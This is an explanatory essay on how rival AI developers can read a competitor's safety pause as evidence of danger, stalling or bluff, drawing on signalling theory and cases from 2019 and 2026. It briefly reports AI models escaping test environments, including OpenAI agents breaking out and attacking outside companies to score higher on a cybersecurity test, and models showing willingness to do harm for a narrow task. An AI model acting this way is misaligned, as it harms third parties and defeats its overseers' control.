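# A developer's safety slowdown as a signal of danger to rival AI developers

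## What a rival can learn from a safety slowdown

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and would keep its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, and an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Competitors had to guess what else OpenAI knew.

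The announcement is an example of a safety slowdown, a developer's visible decision to delay, restrict or stop some of the work that makes its models more capable, with safety as the stated reason. In 2026, the industry calls this "pacing". Here, "the leader" means the developer that slows down, and "a rival" means a competitor that sees the slowdown and must decide how to respond.

### Private information

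A leading developer has what economists call private information about its models, such as how they behave in internal tests, how a training run is going, and which near misses never reached the press. OpenAI had a good deal of it in August 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers wanted, but competitors could not examine those models. OpenAI had also not yet published the technical report it had promised on the July breach. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that it was hard to say whether the new safeguards were adequate without those details.

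A leading developer's actions can reveal some of what it keeps private, because it would act differently in different situations. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI faced a possible stock market listing and growing competition, pressures that would normally push a developer to speed up. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the computation it monitors. If a company gives up time and money that it would have kept had it seen nothing wrong, a rival has some reason to think it saw a problem. Signalling theory, the branch of economics that studies when actions carry information, addresses how strong that reason is.

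The same inference applies to developers that carry on. Three days after OpenAI announced its pause, Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, considered what it implied about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had not announced a pause. Anthropic's work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend) might be ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models might be less capable and so not yet show the same problems, or it might be seeing warning signs that it had not discussed. A rival's engineers can ask which of these explanations applies to their own company. They may not know either, because a laboratory that has never seen its models misbehave may have safe models, weak ones, or poor monitoring.

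### Danger, weakness or bluff

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published the day after OpenAI's announcement, the technology writer Siegler (2026) listed most of the possible explanations for the slowdown. Cynics would say the companies were trying to shut out competitors. The companies might also want to curb their spending before going public, or might have run out of computing capacity. Or they might really dislike what they saw in their newest models. These explanations fall into three readings.

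The leading developer may have slowed down to deal with something worrying it saw in a test or an incident. A rival that believes this has reason to look for the same problem in its own systems.

**The leader is weak or stuck.** On this reading, a training run has disappointed, or money or chips are short, and the developer blames safety because it is a respectable excuse. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed some internet users' suspicion that "paused for safety" would become a template for explaining poor training runs, and noted that outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. Liu also reported that investors were unhappy with OpenAI's finances: revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while the operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Financial pressure makes a voluntary pause more expensive,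 and so stronger evidence that the safety concern is sincere, but it also gives a company a motive to find excuses. A summer pause could only excuse later results, since the second quarter ended in June. A rival that settles on this reading will want to speed up while the leader is in difficulty.

One reading is that **the leader is bluffing**. It has found nothing that would justify the slowdown, and it wants either to slow others or to look good. A rival that accepts this reading will ignore the warning. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press, describes OpenAI's announced pause in frontier model training as the latest fashion in American AI circles for showing off what one's models can do. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics suspect the other motive, saying that a slowdown among the largest companies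 could entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up. A company can't achieve that by pausing alone. It needs competitors to follow or a government to bind them, so this suspicion applies mostly to the calls for common rules that tend to accompany a pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made such a call in the briefing before the announcement, asking for tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries, though a sincere leader would have asked for the same thing.

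A safety slowdown can be a sign of both danger and weakness. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argued that safety is an AI company's product, and that OpenAI had to stop and fix its unreliable models because it would not last long selling them. On that account, a model that breaks out of its test environment is both a hazard and a defect, and a rival would be right to draw both conclusions.

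### What slows, and what an outsider can see of it

Two of the four main forms of slowdown are release delays and restricted access. In a release delay, the developer finishes a model and withholds it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Restricted access is milder, since the developer offers the model to a few chosen users. A slowdown can also come at a government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. A rival learns from that kind of slowdown what officials fear, which may differ from what the developer knows.

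A training pause stops some of the training that would produce stronger models. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. The remaining form of slowdown is a transfer of people or computing power from capability work to safety work. Anthropic used this form too, and was moving more than 100 technical staff from its capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

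| Form | What an outsider can see | What can continue out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay | No product appears; the reason is visible only if the developer gives one | Internal use of the model; training of its successor |
| Restricted access | Chosen users have the model and can test it | Internal use of the model; training of its successor |
| Training pause | Almost nothing until the developer announces it | Other training runs, small experiments, product work |
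| Moving staff or computing power | The developer's own figures, and whatever employees pass on | Capability work by everyone who did not move |

Training pauses are the hardest slowdowns to observe, and outsiders can misjudge them badly, as they did in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging, because OpenAI had paused days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents with its own models that had come to light about a month before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives no start date, but given the timing, the pause was very likely under way or already over while commentators were asking whether Anthropic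 would ever slow down.

An announcement does not fully solve the problem. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong forum post about the November delay, asked how anyone could rule out "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake after such a public statement. The risk of exposure is a real check, but it works slowly and only if employees can tell what the schedule would otherwise have been.

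A developer can also withhold a model while it trains the successor. Withholding a finished model costs revenue, but the researchers and chips remain available for the next one, which the withheld model can help build. Anthropic's November measures included a new 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for capability research. After that, the model can assist the research even if no customer has access to it. So a rival cannot conclude from a release delay that the leader's research has slowed.

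A developer can also pause training without delaying its next releases. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the training pause would affect later ones, so customers might notice nothing for months. Even a real training pause can be partial. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the November delay, and Amodei expected this work to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

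### Which hazard

A rival that believes the leader found danger still needs to know what sort. A misuse hazard is harm done by people who use a model, such as a criminal who uses it to find weak points in a hospital's network and then holds the patient records to ransom. Most of that harm falls on third parties. A loss-of-control hazard is harm done by a model acting against its developer's intentions. In the July breach, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and attacked outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. This kind of harm can also fall on the developer. OpenAI had to halt work and rebuild its research environment, and experts told Forlini that the computing bill for the investigation alone was probably between $4 million and $15 million.

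Amodei (2026) makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on what each risk depends on. The risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can inspect the model's internals, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

A rival can get a hint about the hazard from the form of the slowdown. Withholding a model from the public guards against misuse but does little about a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory, so a training pause points more towards loss of control. But a pause can also reflect concern about misuse. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to improve alignment and partly to protect its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and put to any use.

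Hazards also differ in whom they threaten. A developer-specific hazard comes from one developer's own training, infrastructure or mistakes. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by an outside supplier. A rival with a correctly configured environment faces little risk from that error unless it uses the same supplier. A shared hazard comes from methods or capabilities that the rival also has or will soon have. Reinforcement learning, which other leading developers also use, can teach a model to collect its reward by cheating or doing damage. Both OpenAI and Anthropic named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their problems.

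The same event can reveal problems specific to one developer and problems that rivals' models may share. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A rival could reasonably disregard the security failure and still have reason to test its own models for the two faults.

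### Belief and competitive position

A slowdown can change what a rival believes about the danger, and it changes the rival's competitive position. The competitive effect does not depend on the leader's motive, since a leader loses the same amount of time whether it stops because it is stuck or because it is frightened. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a rival three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the gap. A sham pause may change what rivals believe without delaying the leader.

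The two effects can conflict. The warning gives a rival reason to take care, while the opening gives it reason to press on and win the customers whom the leader can no longer serve with the best model. But a rival that was cutting corners to keep up may also have room to take more care once the leader slows. Outsiders can't infer a rival's beliefs from its behaviour alone. A company that keeps going may think the warning is false, or it may believe the warning but find the opportunity too good to miss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) set OpenAI's pause beside an argument from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the real danger lies in concentrating AI in a few companies. That argument is about who should have the technology, and it doesn't show what Meta's own researchers thought of the hazard OpenAI had described.

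Whether a safety slowdown makes other developers more careful depends on a series of questions. Does the slowdown set the leader back enough for a rival to believe it? Does the rival take it as a sign of danger, weakness or a bluff? Does the hazard exist in the rival's own systems? If the rival thinks so, does it slow down or try to get ahead? Can the leader change any of these answers by showing its evidence?

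## When a slowdown is believable evidence of danger

A leader that slows down usually says why, and rivals hear the explanation long before they can check anything else. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that the listener can't verify and that carries no extra burden for the speaker if it is false. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but can't lie, at the other. "We have found something dangerous in our newest model" is close to cheap talk, because competitors can't inspect the model and the sentence takes no more effort to write when it is untrue.

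### What a leader's word is worth

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much such statements can convey. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how serious a danger is, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where each side does as well as it can given what the other does, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences grow more alike.

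A leader has to be vague about the danger to be believed, as a simple example shows. Suppose the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rival wants to slow down by exactly that amount. The leader wants the rival to slow down by 0.1 more, because it profits from the extra delay. The rival therefore can't trust an exact report. If the leader saw a danger of 0.5, it would report 0.6, the rival would learn to subtract 0.1, and the leader would then add more.

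The leader can still inform the rival with two rough messages, "minor" and "serious". If the leader says "serious" whenever the danger exceeds 0.3, the rival responds with the middle of each range, which is 0.15 after "minor" and 0.65 after "serious". A leader that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no leader gains by choosing the wrong word. The dividing line is 0.5 minus twice the leader's bias, so it falls to zero when the bias reaches 0.25. Beyond that point the leader would call every danger serious, and the rival would learn nothing from the message.

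*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes the two extreme cases. If sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, both end up as well off as if the sender's message had carried no information.

Competing AI developers are somewhere in between. A model that escapes control could hurt all of them, so a leader that has found such a hazard has some reason to want its rivals to know. But the leader also gains time and customers whenever a rival slows, even if it has found no hazard. That commercial gain is the bias in the calculation above. Where it is large, a rival should give the leader's words almost no weight. A bare warning about misuse probably deserves even less weight than one about loss of control, because the leader has less to lose if the rival ignores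 it.

### Spence's separating condition

Actions can convey information that words can't if they cost some senders more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. Applicants in the less productive group are worth 1 to the employer, and those in the more productive group are worth 2. Any applicant can acquire education, which in this example teaches nothing useful. An amount y of education costs someone in the less productive group y in money and effort, but costs someone in the more productive group only y/2.

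Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will then acquire either none or exactly y*, since any other amount costs effort and earns nothing more. The lower group stays away from education if

1 > 2 − y*

and the upper group acquires it if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer's rule is then right every time. The two groups separate, meaning they act differently and so reveal which group they belong to. If they act alike, they pool, and the employer learns nothing. Spence points out that an applicant "need not think of himself as signaling". Similarly, a developer that stops to repair a fault may send a signal without thinking about its rivals.

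A slowdown separates on the same logic. Let G be what a developer gains if others read its slowdown as a sign of danger, for instance because rivals ease off or officials approve. Let H be the harm that a developer that has found danger expects to avoid by slowing. Slowing costs that developer C₁ in lost time and revenue, and it costs a developer that has found nothing C₂. The slowdown is believable evidence of danger if

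G + H > C₁ (slowing pays for the developer that found danger)

G < C₂ (slowing does not pay for the developer that found nothing).

In Spence's example, the better applicants give up less to send the signal. Here the two developers may lose the same amount of time and money, and they differ in that only one of them gets H.

The second condition implies that slowdowns become weaker evidence of danger the more others reward them. If nobody rewards them, G is zero and a developer that has found no danger has no reason to slow down, so even a modest pause is good evidence. As rivals and governments respond more generously, G grows and faking a slowdown becomes more tempting. Rivals that slow down whenever the leader does would therefore weaken the signal they rely on.

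### Why a high cost is not enough

When a company gives up a great deal to slow down, this is evidence that it has found danger only if a developer that had found none would have lost too much by doing the same. At least three kinds of developer can slow down with little loss without having found any danger.

A developer whose training run isn't producing a better model loses little by stopping it. A developer short of computing power can stop training and use the chips to serve paying customers, and may even make money by doing so. A developer far ahead of everyone else can wait two months and still release first. This last case was less plausible in 2026, because the leading developers were so close, but it would matter again if one of them pulled far ahead.

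How much a developer loses by pausing can be a very misleading sign of whether it has found danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy developer loses 10 for each week it pauses and a stalled one loses 2. Any developer gains 20 by appearing to have found danger. A developer that really has found danger is otherwise healthy, and it avoids an expected harm of 60 only if it completes the pause, because the repair takes that long. Each developer pauses if it gains more than it loses.

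| Length of pause | Danger found | Stalled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 weeks | Pauses | Pauses | Pauses |
| 2 to 8 weeks | Pauses | Pauses | Carries on |
| 8 to 10 weeks | Carries on | Pauses | Carries on |
| Over 10 weeks | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |

A four-week pause rules out the healthy bluffer, which would lose 40 to gain 20, but not the stalled developer, which would lose only 8. No length of pause is a sign of danger alone. A nine-week pause looks like a greater sacrifice, but only a stalled developer would make it. Between two and eight weeks, a rival learns no more from a longer pause than from a shorter one. Spence found the same in the job market, where raising the educational requirement within its effective range demanded more effort from applicants without sorting them any better.

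Spence also stressed that a difference in costs is necessary for signalling but not sufficient. If education were available only in amounts of one unit or three, one unit would be too little to deter the lower group, and three would be more than the upper group would find worthwhile. A developer's options are often limited in the same way. It can release a model or withhold it, or start a large training run or forgo it, and there may be no option in between that would work as a signal.

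A signal can also become uninformative because everyone sends it. In another of Spence's equilibria, the employer assumes that anyone without the required education belongs to the lower group. If the requirement is low enough, everybody meets it to avoid being placed there, and the employer learns nothing from their education. The same could happen in AI if officials and customers regarded any developer that never pauses as reckless. Every developer would then take a short safety pause before a big release, and rivals would be right not to treat these pauses as evidence of danger.

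The employer in Spence's model hires many people, learns how productive they are and corrects its mistaken beliefs. A rival AI developer sees only a handful of slowdowns and may never learn what the leader had found, so it can go on misinterpreting them for years. But Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and he treated the cost of a signal as a substitute for one. The few frontier developers face the same competitors repeatedly, so a record of honest or dishonest warnings can also affect whether rivals believe a new one.

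### Google's late flagship

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro shows what a stalled developer can look like from outside. In May 2026, Google said it expected to release this flagship model in June (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). It missed that date and another in mid-July. By August, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) counted three missed deadlines. On 3 September, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon".

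None of the explanations reported in the press concerned danger. Babu, summarising for Reuters a Bloomberg report based on ten current and former employees, wrote that Google was trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in coding. Google had changed the training data for that purpose in late June, but the results were disappointing, as Li also noted in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*. Three engineers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told Nolan that the company had not given coding enough priority. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) had described the same worry in April, before the first deadline. Shao cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several candidate versions because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models, and added that the company's computing supply remained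 tight.

Insiders offered other causes too. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* reported complaints about layers of stakeholders and about coding projects that overlapped across divisions. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) also blamed morale, which Google disputed. Even with many employees talking, outsiders could not tell how much each cause contributed.

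Google did not give safety as the reason for the delay, so this was not a safety slowdown. But without the leaks, it would have been hard to tell apart from one. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the company was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government on model testing and broader frameworks". A company holding back a dangerous model could have said the same. Google's other releases would not have shown whether safety was the reason either. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that Google released three smaller models in July while the flagship stayed in testing, but a hazard might appear only in the largest model.

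OpenAI was also holding back GPT-5.6 that summer, at the US government's request. Anthropic, as Babu noted, had disabled its two most advanced models for all users after an export control order on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions later that month, once Anthropic had added safeguards. So for part of June, three leading American developers each had a top model that the general public couldn't use, one because of a problem with coding, one because of a government request, and one because of an export control order. A rival that looked only at release dates might have explained all three delays the same way.

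Nobody seems to have taken Google's delay as a warning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted "Gemini who?" on X, and a Google employee told Axios, "We're behind". The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 3% after the Bloomberg report. A fall like that gives a stalled company a motive to cite safety, but Google didn't. One likely reason is that the employees describing the coding problem to reporters would have contradicted that explanation. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the cynical view that a developer in trouble will always use safety as an excuse.

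### Putting numbers on the inference

A rival can combine all this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. To illustrate with made-up figures, before the slowdown the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader has found danger, a 20% chance that it has stalled, and a 70% chance of neither. The rival also estimates that a developer would slow down and cite safety 60% of the time after finding danger, 50% of the time when stalled, and 5% of the time otherwise, which covers bluffs.

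To update, the rival multiplies its starting belief in each explanation by the chance of a slowdown under that explanation. This gives 0.06 for danger, 0.10 for a stall and 0.035 for neither, which add up to 0.195. The rival then divides each result by that total. Its belief in danger rises from 10% to about 31%, but its belief in a stall rises from 20% to about 51%.

The rival now thinks danger is three times as likely as it did before, but its best guess is that the leader has stalled. A developer that has found danger is twelve times as likely to slow down as one with no problems, so the slowdown is strong evidence that the leader has a problem of some kind. But a developer that has found danger is only 1.2 times as likely to slow down as one that has stalled, so the slowdown has barely changed the rival's initial view that a stall was twice as likely as danger.

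Now suppose the leader slows in a way that stalled and bluffing developers rarely choose. A developer that has found danger would still slow this way 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a stalled developer and 1% for one with no problem.

| Situation | Belief before | Chance of an ordinary slowdown | Belief after it | Chance of a hard-to-fake slowdown | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
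| Danger found | 10% | 60% | 31% | 60% | 69% |
| Stalled | 20% | 50% | 51% | 10% | 23% |
| Neither | 70% | 5% | 18% | 1% | 8% |

The belief in danger rises from 31% to 69% entirely because the imitators drop out, since frightened developers behave just as they did before. This is Spence's condition expressed in probabilities, and a signal doesn't have to be perfect to meet it.

The result depends on frightened developers being willing to take the harder step. If only 20% of them would, rivals' belief in danger reaches only about 43%. A slowdown so severe that hardly any developer would choose it, even with good reason, is of little use as a signal because rivals will almost never see it.

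The assumption about stalled developers matters most. If they cite safety only 20% of the time, perhaps because their employees talk to reporters as Google's did, an ordinary slowdown raises the rival's estimate of danger to about 44%. The rival can also look, without the leader's help, for signs that the leader is doing well, such as strong recent releases or plentiful computing power. If it lowers its starting estimate of a stall from 20% to 5% because of those signs, and moves the difference to "neither", an ordinary slowdown raises its estimate of danger to about 47%.

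The absence of a slowdown is also evidence, though weaker, that there is no danger. Under the first set of figures, if the leader carries on, a rival's belief in danger falls from 10% to about 5%. It doesn't fall further because, under those figures, 40% of developers that find danger carry on anyway.

How certain a rival needs to be depends on what it would do next. If it can test its own models for the suspected fault in a week, a 31% chance is ample reason to run the test. Stopping its largest training run on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

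### Four ways to pay for a signal

Knowing how and when a slowdown's costs arise helps identify slowdowns that are hard to fake. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by whether the sender incurs the cost immediately or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. The paper is about states that threaten war, whose private information is how determined they are to carry out the threat. For a developer, the equivalent of the threat is a promise to stay slow until it has dealt with the hazard.

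| | The sender pays in any case | The bill depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk costs: computing power left idle | Reducible costs: revenue that comes back only if the developer does the safety work |
| **Pays later** | Instalment costs: a permanent monitoring overhead | Tied hands: a published commitment to stop |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four mechanisms to AI. Its summary defines a costly signal as one where the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition is narrower than Quek's scheme, because a sender bears sunk and instalment costs even if it keeps its word.

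Computing power that sits idle during a pause is lost for good, so the developer can't retract the signal later. A stalled developer can bear this loss most easily, though, because it had no good use for the chips anyway. A developer that is short of computing power would lose much more by leaving chips idle, so idle chips would be good evidence that a shortage isn't the reason for the pause. But outsiders can rarely tell whether chips are idle or have been moved to serving customers, which would offset part of the loss.

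A published commitment to stop ties the developer's hands. The developer gives up almost nothing by making it, but breaking it would bring lost trust, angry employees or legal trouble. CSET gives public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example. The best commitments name a trigger in advance, such as a given score on a test of hacking ability. When the developer later stops, a rival has reason to think that the model reached that score. A commitment loses most of its value as a signal if the developer can quietly rewrite it, or if outsiders can't tell whether the developer has stopped.

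Instalment costs are fixed costs incurred in the future. Quek's main example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and keeping it running is an instalment cost. A permanent monitoring overhead, such as OpenAI's 20%, is also an instalment cost. Monitoring may catch the next incident, which benefits a developer worried about its models but not one that is bluffing. An overhead of that size is also hardest to bear when computing power is scarce, so a developer that is stopping for lack of chips would be reluctant to take it on.

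The weakness of monitoring as a signal is that the developer can cut it later. Quek separates instalment costs that the sender can't escape, or would lose more by stopping than by continuing, from those it might fail to keep up. Monitoring is the second kind unless a contract or a regulator requires it. For this kind, Quek argues, a sender may also need to tie its hands. The developer could do so by publishing how much monitoring it does and accepting some penalty for doing less. CSET's examples of instalment costs, which include lasting verification of AI systems and tools that account for chips in data centres, would also make such a promise easier to check.

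Reducible costs are the easiest to misclassify. The sender pays now and can offset the cost later, but only by following through. One of Quek's examples is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters cost money immediately, but they reduce the cost of war if the government carries out its threat to fight. A delayed model release may look similar, because the developer loses revenue now and collects it when the model comes out. It fits Quek's definition only if the revenue depends on the safety work, for example because large customers will buy the repaired model but would refuse an unrepaired one. If customers would come back anyway, the developer loses only the smaller amount of revenue that it never recovers, which a bluffing developer could also afford.

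Moving staff to safety work may be a better example of a reducible cost. The developer immediately loses the capability research those staff were doing, and the time they spend learning the new job is useful only if they stay and do it. A developer that planned to move everyone back in a month would have trained them for almost no benefit. CSET gives the similar example of investing in models whose inner workings are easier to interpret. This costs money at the start, but a developer can recoup it by using the models.

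Most real signals combine several mechanisms, as Quek emphasises, and their nature can change over time. When a developer announces a six-week pause, it has not yet lost any time. The six weeks are an instalment cost, which rivals have to trust the developer to bear, and each week becomes a sunk cost only as it passes. A rival should therefore be more convinced at the end of the pause than on the day of the announcement, if it can see that the pause took place. Quek also tested the four mechanisms in survey experiments, which are evidence about how people judge such signals, not about what the signals can logically prove.

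The sacrifices that best help a rival tell danger from a stall are those that continue after a stall would have ended. A stalled developer gives up little by pausing while its training is going badly, but it expects to solve the problem and wants to be free to restart as soon as it does. Suppose the leader promises not to restart until outside reviewers agree that it has fixed a named hazard, and that breaking the promise would be visible and damaging to the leader. A developer that is really worried about the hazard loses little by making this promise, because it would not have wanted to restart sooner. A stalled developer would lose more, because the reviewers could keep it from restarting after it had solved its training problem.

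## Withheld models: when a warning also advertises a capability

A stalled developer can blame safety concerns for a missing product, but that excuse is harder to sustain if the developer has to show the product. A developer that withholds a finished model can publish test scores and samples and let a few outsiders try the model. This evidence does much to dispel the suspicion that the developer has stalled, but it also shows competitors that the capability exists, which gives them a reason to hurry.

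### Danger and capability in one announcement

A rival that believes a model is "too dangerous to release" learns that someone could use it to do harm, and also that the leading developer has built a powerful model. A warning about danger also reveals capability because most dangerous abilities have valuable uses. For example, a model that can find security holes for attackers can also find them for a system's owner.

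Developers find it hard to warn about a new capability without seeming to boast. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. He observed that a new and powerful capability is often enough to create both risk and scientific credit. Researchers who hear a laboratory claim that its work is risky therefore assume that it is also claiming credit.

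A warning about a withheld model can encourage rivals more than it deters them, because it also reveals that the model can be built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would have to spend 30 to try to build a similar model and would earn 100 if it succeeded. It puts its chance of success at 20%, so the attempt is worth 20 on average and the rival doesn't try. Then the leading developer announces that it has such a model and is withholding it. The rival now knows that such a model can be built and raises its estimate to 50%, so the attempt is worth 50 on average, which is 20 more than it costs.

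The rival must also subtract any harm it expects to suffer itself. It might subtract 5 for misuse, which mostly hurts other people, and go ahead. If the model could wreck the rival's own systems, it might subtract 25 and stay out. In the misuse case, the rival speeds up because it believes the whole warning.

An ordinary product launch would also have revealed the capability, and in more detail. So a warning speeds rivals up more than a launch only if it makes the capability look more impressive or leaves customers waiting for another developer to offer it. Compared with silence, almost any announcement gives rivals something to pursue. A leader can avoid this by withholding the model without announcing it, but then it gives no warning about the danger.

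### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It could continue a given opening with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model, the training code and the training data because, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use them to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The warning was about misuse, with examples including fake news, impersonation and spam.

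OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first, while people discussed the implications. MIT Technology Review reported that the first public version was 8% of the size of the full model. In May OpenAI adopted a "staged release," publishing larger versions one at a time while selected partners studied the largest. It published the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

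The delay probably cost OpenAI little money, since it was a non-profit laboratory with no product built on GPT-2. But OpenAI lost some standing among researchers. In a retrospective, CSET recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the delay as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

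Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the claim that its model was dangerous as clickbait. VentureBeat listed François Chollet, the founder of the Keras software library, among those who called the episode a publicity stunt. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," wrote Matt Gardner, a language researcher, in a post that The Next Web reproduced. He complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had.

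Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was worried about impersonation and fabricated news, and wanted a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher who described the exchange with Anandkumar in an essay that week, thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff could well have been alarmed by the fake articles, but the company also had a history of promoting immature work through dramatic publicity.

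KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the suspected motive for delaying the model's release: journalists would write more about research that sounded dangerous, and the coverage would raise the perceived value of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI stood to gain a lot of attention and gave up little revenue, so a laboratory with no real worries could have done the same. Under the separating condition, that makes the delay weak evidence of danger, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere.

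Lipton also objected that GPT-2 was a normal step forward that any of tens of equally strong groups might have produced within a month or two. If so, OpenAI had no secret to protect. But he underestimated the time. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model, and by then several groups had built one or tried to.

| 2019 | Who | What they built | What they released | Main reason |
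|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Hugging Face, an AI company | A version of GPT-2 | Nothing larger than OpenAI had released | Fairness to OpenAI |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a model for writing fake news | Code and smaller models; the largest only to researchers who asked, until September | A middle way between secrecy and openness |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | Not the full-size model, after first planning to | Support for a norm of caution |
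| August | Nvidia, the chip maker | Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters | Code, but not the model | Fear of bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| August | Students at Brown University | A copy of the full GPT-2 | Everything | To show that copying was easy |
| September | Salesforce, a software company | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters | Everything | To help researchers counter misuse |

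Some of the groups that held back did not accept OpenAI's account of the danger. AI21, an Israeli company that trained a similar model, said people were overestimating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly withheld some models on grounds of risk. A rival's restraint is therefore poor evidence that it believed the warning, since it may have held back out of politeness or worry about its own press coverage.

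*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, originally criticised OpenAI's delay. Salesforce's release is therefore better evidence that it disagreed with OpenAI's policy than that the policy started a race.

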